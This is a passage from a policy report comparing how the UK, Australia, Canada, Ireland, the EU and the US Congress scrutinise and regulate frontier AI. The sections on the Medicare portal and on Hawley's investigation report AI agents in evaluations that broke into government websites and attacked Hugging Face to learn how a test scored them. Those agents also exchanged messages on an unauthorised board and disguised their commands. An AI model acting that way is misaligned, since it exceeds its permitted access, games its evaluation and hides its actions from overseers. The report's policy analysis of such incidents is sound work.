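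The UK's claim to access rested more on separate agreements. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that three leading developers had promised that summer to give access to their models to the taskforce that became AISI. The detailed contracts were still being negotiated in November, and he called them "hugely complex" because of the commercial and security interests involved.

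Chinese companies made no promise. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked why China had not joined the agreement on testing. Clifford replied that China had taken part in everything open to all 28 countries, but that the session on testing was only for governments with "aligned values" and the companies operating in their jurisdictions. He added that Chinese and Western developers did not serve each other's markets. This answer was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds. In 2026 the BIST Committee was concerned that British firms can easily download and adopt Chinese open-weight models.

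### Whether the developers kept their promise

Six months later, SITC tried to find out whether the testing was happening. Politico had reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet. When MPs asked the science secretary which models AISI would test, she did not confirm any.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated the report with caution, saying it was concerned by "suggestions" that AISI could not get access to unreleased models, and that this would undermine the institute's mission "if true". Some press coverage dropped the caution. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, stated as fact that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models. The committee had not established this itself, and it made its recommendations mostly to get the government to say what had happened.

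It asked ministers to publish which models AISI had tested before release, how, and with what results. It also asked them to say whether developers had then made changes or had declined to make changes that AISI wanted, and to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons. The request was sensible because bad publicity is almost the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise. Answers would also have shown whether the Politico report was right.

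SITC's chair, Greg Clark, described the promise more firmly than the official texts do. He told Rowe that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models to AISI. Anthropic broke the agreement as Clark described it when it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without British testing, but it is much harder to say whether the release broke the agreement as published.

The Labour government originally meant to remove this uncertainty. According to Jackson, its planned bill would have legally required companies to keep the promises they made in November 2023. In November 2024, the technology secretary said he would bring in the law within a year.

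### The Council of Europe's convention

The only international agreement on AI meant to be legally binding came from the Council of Europe, not the summits. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* lists the UK, the United States, Israel and the EU among the first signatories. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, according to a speech in Hansard's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025).

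Countries that join the convention must "adopt or maintain measures" to protect human dignity, equality, transparency and accountability whenever AI is developed or used, according to Mondaq. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that the convention also contains more specific duties on managing risks and providing remedies (Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). Each country must have an independent body to oversee compliance, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The JCHR's proposed regulator could do this, though an existing body might also be able to.

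A country that signs a convention shows that it intends to join, but it is not bound until it ratifies and the convention comes into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force in October 2026. The EU had moved closer to joining in March, when the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) gave Parliament's consent to the EU's accession.

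The JCHR, like the Law Society and JUSTICE, asked the government to consult the public on a plan for ratification. Some of the committee's witnesses wanted faster action. *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, a submission from the civil society law group ECNL, urged the government to ratify promptly.

Ministers have not said when the UK will ratify the convention. When Clement-Jones asked for a date on 23 June 2026, Baroness Lloyd answered that the convention was flexible and created no new human rights obligations, according to the record on Westminster Brief. She added that countries could implement it through sector-led regulation, which the UK already has. If so, it is hard to see why the UK has not ratified it after two years. Narayan had told the JCHR in February that the work would be extensive, with the treatment of private companies still undecided. Clement-Jones also quoted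 an earlier government statement that, after ratification, "existing laws and measures will be enhanced".

These positions are compatible if the government intends to apply the convention narrowly, mainly to public bodies. Ratification would then be fairly easy, but it would do little for people harmed by a private company's unfair use of software. Even a broad version would have limits. Computer Weekly reported criticism that the convention lacks enforcement mechanisms and creates loopholes.

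The Joint Committee on Human Rights was less specific about summits, saying the UK should continue to play a leading role in them and "seek to be party to international declarations and agreements on AI safety". It is unclear whether this is a criticism of the UK's refusal to sign the pledge in Paris, because that pledge was about inclusive and sustainable AI.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

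In its report of 18 November 2026, the BIST Committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency by 18 February 2027. SCL reports that the committee wanted negotiating priorities, the ministers responsible and milestones. The committee said the objectives should include cooperation on access to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases. It also asked ministers to assess the options for a convention or treaty.

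Twelve days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the date of their summit in Manchester as 27–28 November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street, the Compact would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
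- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The table compares this with the committee's requests.

| BIST Committee's request | Nearest part of Burnham's proposal | What is still missing |
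|---|---|---|
| Published objectives | The four guardrails | Detail on what countries would have to do |
| Negotiating priorities | Human control as the "core principle" | An order of importance for the rest |
| Responsible ministers | Burnham chairs the new AI Cabinet committee | A named minister to lead the negotiations |
| Milestones | AISI publishes draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami; leaders agree the Compact in Manchester | Steps between the two |
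| Access to models | Checks by independent experts, with AISI's help on offer | A right to see the models |
| Safety assessments | The same checks, and AISI's standards | A duty to complete an assessment before release |
| Incident reporting | Developers report incidents quickly | A deadline, and a list of what counts as an incident |
| High-risk releases | Keeping AI from bad actors | Any means of delaying or preventing a release |
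| Options for a treaty | The Compact itself | An assessment of whether it should be legally binding |

The committee and Burnham are closest on incident reporting and furthest apart on high-risk releases, where the committee wanted governments to cooperate and Burnham offered only a general aim. Burnham has set a date for an agreement, and ministers have until February to address the gaps.

The guardrail on human control goes further than anything on the committee's G20 list, but it is the hardest to turn into a rule. Countries could all agree that people must be able to step in, yet not know how to guarantee it. Their agreement would mean more if it required, for instance, that before training a model, a developer must show it can shut the model down.

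Parts of the Compact also repeat earlier promises. Sixteen developers agreed in Seoul to manage their risks and be open with governments, and the participants at Bletchley accepted outside testing. If the G20 adopted the same principles in another non-binding text, more governments would support them, but companies could refuse a test as easily as before. The committee's request about a treaty matters for this reason, but 10 Downing Street does not mention a treaty in its account of the Compact.

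### Whether British law should wait for an agreement

Burnham has put his guardrails into a proposed international agreement rather than a bill, so a British law may in effect have to wait for an international one, though ministers have not said outright that it must.

One argument for this order is that a British law would have little effect on a model running in another country. Similarly, an emergency "kill switch", which the government has rejected, would work only if countries agreed when and how to use it, according to Mondaq. One set of international rules would also be simpler for companies, and a country that regulated alone might get new models late. In the Lords debate of June 2026, Lord Brooke, a Labour peer, said that any agreement depended on China and on the United States, which wanted to lead the world in AI rather than regulate it internationally.

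Relations with Washington may already have influenced ministers. Jackson reports that anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian in early 2025 that the government was delaying its AI bill to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, who chaired SITC, said her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism from JD Vance and Elon Musk was the reason for the delay.

Committees have tended to reject the argument that domestic safeguards should wait for an international agreement. The BIST Committee said that work on such an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. SITC had taken a similar position at the time of the Bletchley summit. The day after the King's Speech left out the short AI Bill that SITC had asked for, Clark raised the omission with Clifford and Emran Mian. He pointed out that the United States had just issued detailed orders to its own agencies and that the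 EU was going ahead with its AI Act, neither having waited for the summit. Mian answered that the government had not yet seen evidence that British regulators lacked the powers they needed.

SITC also became less hopeful about international rules. In August 2023 it thought that developing governance frameworks "must be an international undertaking", according to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI*. The committee's own *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed* called the coming summit a "golden opportunity" for Britain to lead. By May 2024 the committee had concluded that a global regime might be neither realistic nor desirable, although it still saw benefits in cooperation.

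The United States government's position is the strongest reason not to wait. Jackson reports that at the Paris summit Vice President Vance complained of "excessive regulation" in Europe and wanted an international approach that would encourage AI rather than "strangle" it. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV, and has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. The United States did sign the Council of Europe's convention, but under President Biden. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so he is due to be in office when the G20 meets in Manchester.

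His administration accepts some controls on AI. Lord Markham told the Lords in June that the United States had restricted foreign nationals' access to certain advanced models. The administration seems willing to limit AI when it sets the limits itself. This suggests that it might accept shared technical standards or a way of exchanging incident reports long before it accepted a treaty on what American companies may build.

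Even if Parliament waited for a treaty, it would usually have to pass an Act to give effect to it, because a treaty does not by itself change UK law. Parliament could start with measures that need no foreign consent, such as protecting whistleblowers in Britain and requiring incident reports from companies that sell AI there. But Britain does need an agreement with the United States to have the power to stop a training run in California.

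## What have inquiries in Australia, Canada and Ireland recommended?

Of these three countries, Australia has gone furthest towards a regulator for frontier AI companies. A Senate committee asked for an economy-wide AI law in November 2024, but the government chose to rely on existing laws. In 2026 the government announced a regulator, seven weeks after Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal. A Canadian committee spent twenty months on a bill that would have created an AI commissioner, but the bill died before the committee finished. Ireland's committee had less to decide, because EU law already required the country to enforce rules on AI.

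### Australia's Senate committee

The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Its broad terms of reference covered generative AI, bias and error, and other countries' ways of reducing the risks, according to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*.

Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) made 13 recommendations. The first was for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses of AI, which ministers had already put forward as the third option in their own paper on mandatory guardrails.

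The law would define high-risk uses of AI by general principles and add a list of examples. The committee wanted that list to include general-purpose models, such as large language models, as well as uses. Developers would then have had duties whatever their customers did with the models, which the British white paper of 2023 had tried to avoid. But the entry does not separate frontier models from the rest, so a small model that summarises emails would count as high-risk alongside one that can write malware.

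The committee did not recommend an AI regulator. The only new public body it recommended would monitor automated decisions in government services. That idea came from the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to claim unlawful debts from welfare recipients. Six of the 13 recommendations concerned employees or creative workers. In their *Dissenting report*, the Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds agreed that AI was a major policy challenge but did not want its regulation to get in the way of opportunities such as new jobs.

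The government took about sixteen months to reply. In the meantime, on 2 December 2025, it published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety, to regulate AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, also said in *Harnessing data and digital technology* that AI-specific rules should be a last resort.

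In its reply of 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) grouped the recommendations under seven themes instead of answering each one. On the proposed law, it agreed that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential" but said that established laws would remain the foundation, in effect rejecting the proposal without explicitly saying so.

The reply also described the new Australian AI Safety Institute, which would test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators. The institute "will not be a regulator". It was to get A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, well under a tenth of the British institute's budget.

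### A change of policy in July 2026

Three months later the government reversed its position. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the ministers Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes this as a move from voluntary to mandatory standards, with legislation expected early in 2027. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). But ministers did not adopt the Senate committee's plan. Another law firm, Lander & Rogers, thought the new proposals were more targeted than the 2024 guardrails.

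On 20 August both Houses of the Australian Parliament agreed to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). Hastie, Duniam and Violi, of the opposition, claimed credit by welcoming the government's support for "the Opposition's initiative" (2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). Parliament's audit committee had previously recommended a longer-lasting body, a statutory committee on AI that would provide continuous oversight (Parliament of Australia, *List of recommendations*).

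The new standards and committee could not have been a response to the Medicare incident, because OpenAI had not yet told the government about it.

### What happened at the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public Medicare statistics while searching for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August, when it reviewed past incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed a publicly available government address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that staff checked that inbox only once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

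If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion within a day of discovering it, the government would have known in August. For at least six weeks before that, neither OpenAI nor the Australian authorities had noticed it.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI said the model had not reached personal health records, and Albanese himself called the direct implications minor.

### OpenAI in Sydney

The joint committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who flew in from the United States and began with an apology. A week later, OpenAI sent a regional head of policy to the BIST Committee's hearing in London. Australia got the more senior witness, probably because the company had broken into an Australian government website and needed to repair relations.

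Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and that it had since learned to report even partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. This admission was useful because it concerned the government's defences as well as the company's conduct.

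OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company had found no further incidents involving Australian sites, but was still searching. It was reviewing tests back to November 2025, about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. It had already notified over 100 organisations worldwide. The committee could not check any of these figures. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but this is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic had searched thoroughly.

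Kwon committed OpenAI on one point of policy, saying it would support a compulsory reporting scheme. Duff Gordon said much the same in London.

### The letter to the prime minister

The joint committee had until 30 November to report, but it sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) says the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also asked for an immediate review of the protections on government data and for a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

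The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. A national regulator has little power over laboratories abroad, but a company that wants Australian land and electricity for its computers has a reason to accept Australian terms. The condition gives Australia no influence over companies that train their models elsewhere.

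The letter caused a dispute about the committee's independence. Senator David Pocock, an independent, said the prime minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the news agency saw a copy on which a senior adviser had made suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Pocock feared the committee was serving a political purpose, but Briskey and her Liberal co-chair, Jonno Duniam, insisted it was working independently.

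The marked-up copy shows that the prime minister's office read a draft, but not that the committee changed anything to please it. Part of Pocock's complaint was that the chair had no time to consider changes. Even so, the episode weakens the letter as evidence of the committee's influence, because when the government later said its plans were in line with the committee's early advice, government staff had seen that advice in advance.

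### A regulator before the final report

On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the companies' proposed duties:

- Maintain security controls during development and deployment.
- Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
- Allow independent evaluation.
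- Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
- Publish their safety and security frameworks.
- Respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Eight days later, the BIST Committee recommended a similar division between tester and enforcer for Britain. The Australian announcement did not mention the power to pause training or block a release that the BIST Committee wanted. It also left open which models the rules would cover and when they would start.

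On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies and accepted them all. One was to consider a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it would apply when a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, but a court would have to decide what steps were reasonable for a technology that its own developers do not fully understand.

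The government did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan provided for people able to do the testing. Her society wanted the government to set requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. The AI Safety Institute would find it hard to hire many such testers and investigators on its original budget.

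The joint committee's final report came out about two weeks after the announcement, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes more detailed versions of ideas the government had already accepted. Evaluators inside a company would have "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. Companies training models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would not have to repeat every test. But the British institute, a member of that network, could not get access to Mythos 5.1.

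The committee also recommended protecting information in incident reports, which the government's announcement did not address. Regulators could not use what a company must disclose to certain authorities as grounds for a penalty, but they could still investigate independently and punish the company for what they found. Without this protection, if a developer discovers that its agent has entered a hospital's records, its lawyers may advise it to establish every fact before reporting anything, which is roughly how OpenAI explained its own delay. The protection would let the developer report the same day, but the regulator may then have to prove something the company has already admitted.

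Other recommendations covered a standing parliamentary committee on AI, more money for the AI Safety Institute, a licensing scheme for large data centres, and payment for creators whose work companies use to train models. Pocock dissented on copyright, arguing that AI companies should have to ask permission to use creators' work and that copyright law should not change for three years while the authorities enforced existing protections.

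### Canada's commissioner

When the Australian Senate committee reported in 2024, Sookman (2024) noted in *AI regulation in Australia opportunities and challenges* that it faced many of the questions Canada was struggling with, including whether to have one AI law for the whole economy. Canada already had a draft law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which was the third part of Bill C-27. The government had introduced the bill in June 2022, mainly to replace the country's private-sector privacy law. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology received it in April 2023 and, unlike a British select committee, could amend the text.

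AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of high impact to later regulations. The original text predated ChatGPT and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In autumn 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to add such rules and list the main kinds of high-impact system, such as those used in hiring. The committee was already hearing witnesses, who had to comment on a bill the minister was rewriting.

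The dispute over the regulator concerned its independence. Under the original bill, the minister would hold the main powers, including ordering a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could appoint a senior official in the department as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate powers to that person. Critics objected that the same department was responsible for promoting the AI industry. A commissioner who wanted to shut down a product might have to persuade a minister who had recently promoted the company's investment in Canada. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, is an officer of Parliament with a fixed term.

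The government replied that early enforcement decisions would shape AI policy, so the same minister should direct both enforcement and policy. This argument has some merit when the rules are new and nobody knows how they will work. But it is a reason for the commissioner and the department to talk to each other, which they could do without the commissioner working for the minister. The BIST Committee's design for Britain keeps the useful part of the government's approach by having ministers set the limits and a separate body apply them.

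The Canadian committee never settled the question. It began considering amendments in 2024, starting with the privacy provisions, and had not reached AIDA when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. This ended the session, and the bill lapsed. By then Canada had launched an AI safety institute, which does research and has no powers over companies.

After the April 2025 election, Canada's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and would not simply bring AIDA back. That autumn the Commons committee on privacy and ethics took up AI regulation as a subject of its own. Like the British committees, it had no AI bill to amend.

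### Ireland's AI Office

The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, set up its Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. By then the EU's AI Act required Ireland, like every member state, to name authorities to enforce it. The committee could still ask which bodies these should be and whether they would have enough staff and money.

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its first interim report on 16 December 2025. The report makes 85 recommendations, including measures to establish bodies for governing AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report* (2025).

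The government had already chosen its structure. In September 2025 it named 15 existing authorities to enforce the Act in their own fields and said that a national AI Office would coordinate them from August 2026. In February 2026 it published the outline of a bill to create the office, so the committee cannot take credit for that decision, though it may have affected the details. The structure combines the sectoral approach with a central coordinator, which British politicians often treat as alternatives.

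Ireland's AI Office would not regulate frontier models, because the AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. This is a significant change for Ireland. Its data protection authority is the lead regulator for much of what several of the largest American technology companies do with Europeans' personal data, because those companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

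### Why the three countries differ

| | Australia, 2024 | Australia, 2026 | Canada | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI | Joint Select Committee on AI | House industry committee | Joint Committee on AI |
| Reason for the work | General concern about AI's effects | A new government policy and pressure from the opposition; then the Medicare incident | A government bill | A continuing brief to follow AI, with the EU's AI Act already in force |
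| On a regulator | No general AI regulator | Binding requirements with penalties, and evaluators inside companies | Examined a commissioner inside the minister's department, without reaching a decision | Measures to establish AI governing bodies |
| On frontier models | General-purpose models to count as high-risk | Independent evaluation, incident deadlines and early access for agencies | Considered the minister's late amendments on general-purpose models | Supervision belongs mainly to the European Commission |
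| Government's action | Relied on existing laws; created a testing institute | Announced a frontier regulator before the final report | The bill died in January 2025; no plan to bring it back unchanged | Planned an AI Office to coordinate 15 authorities |

Most of the Irish column follows from EU membership. Ireland must enforce the AI Act whichever government is in office, whereas Canada's plans for an AI law depended on a single bill. Attaching AIDA to a privacy bill made it more likely to fail, because the committee had to work through a long argument about privacy first.

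The Medicare incident explains only part of the change in Australia. The mandatory standards came before it, while the plan for a regulator and the duty to report incidents rapidly came afterwards and closely address what had gone wrong. Labor was in office throughout, so party politics does not explain the change. The Canadian committee debated AIDA in 2023 and 2024, when an agent accidentally breaking into a government website was still hypothetical.

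Australia may also have risked less than Britain by legislating. British ministers were reluctant to do so partly because they feared AISI would lose its early access to American models, whereas Australia's institute was new and small. Companies also want to build in Australia, where OpenAI is involved in a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney. That gives ministers some bargaining power over foreign developers, but also a reason to be lenient when they decide which models the law will cover and how large the penalties will be.

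## How does scrutiny differ where the legislature writes the AI law?

Committees of the European Parliament can amend bills, and they used that power to add rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act, though they failed to make the body that enforces those rules independent. Committees of the US Congress can also write law, and they can compel witnesses, but by December 2026 Congress had not created a regulator for frontier AI. Some American states had passed narrower laws, including one in Illinois that requires a yearly audit.

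### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Parliament began with an inquiry similar to a British one. In June 2020 it set up a special committee on AI with 33 members, chaired by Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The committee's final report, which Parliament adopted in May 2022, was only advisory. Parliament cannot start EU legislation. That is the job of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published its draft AI Act in April 2021, while the special committee was still at work.

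The permanent committees for the internal market and for civil liberties took charge of the draft. Each appointed a rapporteur, the member who leads negotiations on a text. The civil liberties committee chose Tudorache, who had chaired the inquiry, and the internal market committee chose Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat.

The Commission's draft sorted AI mainly by what people used it for. A program that ranked job applicants was high-risk, but a language model that could rank applicants and do many other things did not fit any category. National governments had started to work on this gap before ChatGPT appeared. In spring 2023 the two committees went further and proposed requiring the makers of "foundation models" to assess and reduce the risks before putting a model on the market. Parliament approved its position in June by 499 votes to 28.

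Companies had lobbied against this kind of rule. Time magazine reported that month that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties. France and Germany had young AI companies that they hoped would compete with American ones.

Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules, and the compromise of December 2023 set two levels of them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25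 computing operations.

An advisory committee could have recommended all of this, but the three governments had a reason to settle with Parliament because the AI Act could not pass without its agreement.

### The AI Office

Parliament's negotiators had less success over who would enforce the rules. Parliament's 2023 text would have created an AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The AI Office is instead part of the Commission's department for digital policy, which also promotes the European AI industry. Critics of Canada's planned commissioner objected to the same combination of enforcement and industry promotion in one department.

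The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began must comply by August 2027. The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

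The Office therefore has most of the powers that AISI lacks, but developers do not need its approval before they release a model. It should hear about the largest models early, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, and the developer can learn this before training ends. The Act does not give the Office an express power to pause training, which the BIST Committee wants a British regulator to have.

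Members of the European Parliament monitor the Office through a working group of the same two committees, which Benifei chairs with Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. They can question officials and put written questions to the Commission. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that is far too drastic a response to a disagreement about AI, and it cannot dismiss the head of the Office. Its committees cannot force a company to attend. When Amazon declined invitations to discuss conditions in its warehouses, Parliament took away the company's lobbyists' entry badges in February 2024.

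The members' main complaint in 2025 was about the code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties. In March, several members who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that the latest draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they thought departed from what Parliament had agreed. The final code, published in July, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model poses other risks, including to fundamental rights, which partly addresses the complaint.

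Members had no vote on the code. They also could not stop the Commission from withdrawing its proposed law on AI liability, a plan it announced in February 2025. Axel Voss, who was leading Parliament's work on the proposal, objected, but a committee cannot amend a bill once the Commission withdraws it.

### The licence OpenAI asked for

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM favoured rules for particular uses of AI over a new agency.

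The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as face recognition. It also proposed letting people sue AI companies for harm.

Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. In September 2026 OpenAI changed its position again and said it wanted to work with Congress on "mandatory national AI safety requirements", according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Such requirements need not include a licence. In 2023 there was a hearing but no bill ready to pass, so a witness's support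 for regulation was less useful than it would have been with one.

Blumenthal and Hawley's next proposal was more modest. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

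The bill does not require a system to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming report could still release the system. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing or a new agency. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators had therefore put off deciding on a regulator until there was test evidence to inform the decision. This would have been a reasonable plan if Congress had passed the bill in 2025.

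### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

Hawley, by then chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions, demanded records of how OpenAI handles rogue AI, and set a deadline of 1 October.

Much of the letter relied on an assessment by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They had spent six days at OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scoring them, and some had disguised the commands they ran.

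Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that the agents were misbehaving and continuing the tests anyway, which he called "reckless". The assessment does not establish this, because it did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. His point about the researchers' limited access was stronger, because they could not query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity and OpenAI had redacted details about it. A congressional committee could use a subpoena to try to get those details, which the BIST Committee could not do from London.

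Whether a committee uses its subpoena power depends on who controls the committee. House members asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August. The company sent some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones, which expected the Senate's investigation to go the same way. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Greg Casar, one of the members pressing OpenAI, is a Democrat and so belongs to the minority party, whose members cannot normally issue a subpoena by themselves.

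That will change in January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Senator Ed Markey joked that his party would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hawley, a Republican, will lose his chairmanship, and his successor can decide whether to continue the investigation.

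### Why there is still no federal regulator

By autumn 2026, members of both parties were asking for a law, but any one of several people could stop their bills.

The 2025 testing bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose Republican chair, Ted Cruz, was working on a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their talks were at a standstill on 29 September 2026 and that the committee would not act before the election. Two weeks earlier, Blumenthal and Hawley had asked the leaders of Congress for a vote on their own bill.

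The same day, the Democrat Mark Warner tried to pass another AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that one senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (quoted in Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The ordinary route is slower and needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes for most bills (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill that passed the Senate would then have needed time in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before a six-week recess.

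Members also disagree about what a law should do. These are some of the main bills, as the U.S. Senate's text, Solender, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describe them.

| Bill and sponsors | Who would have the power | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy secretary | Test systems and demand code, data and weights |
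| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Commerce secretary | Suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Homeland security secretary | Order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A new federal agency | Protect the public from AI risks; advanced development would pause until the agency existed |

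Only the last bill requires a new agency. The other three give powers to members of the president's cabinet, whom he can dismiss. The FRONTIER Act is the closest to what the BIST Committee wants, because its emergency power covers models that a company is still developing or using internally. But a commerce secretary who works for a president opposed to regulating AI might never use that power.

### The case against a regulator

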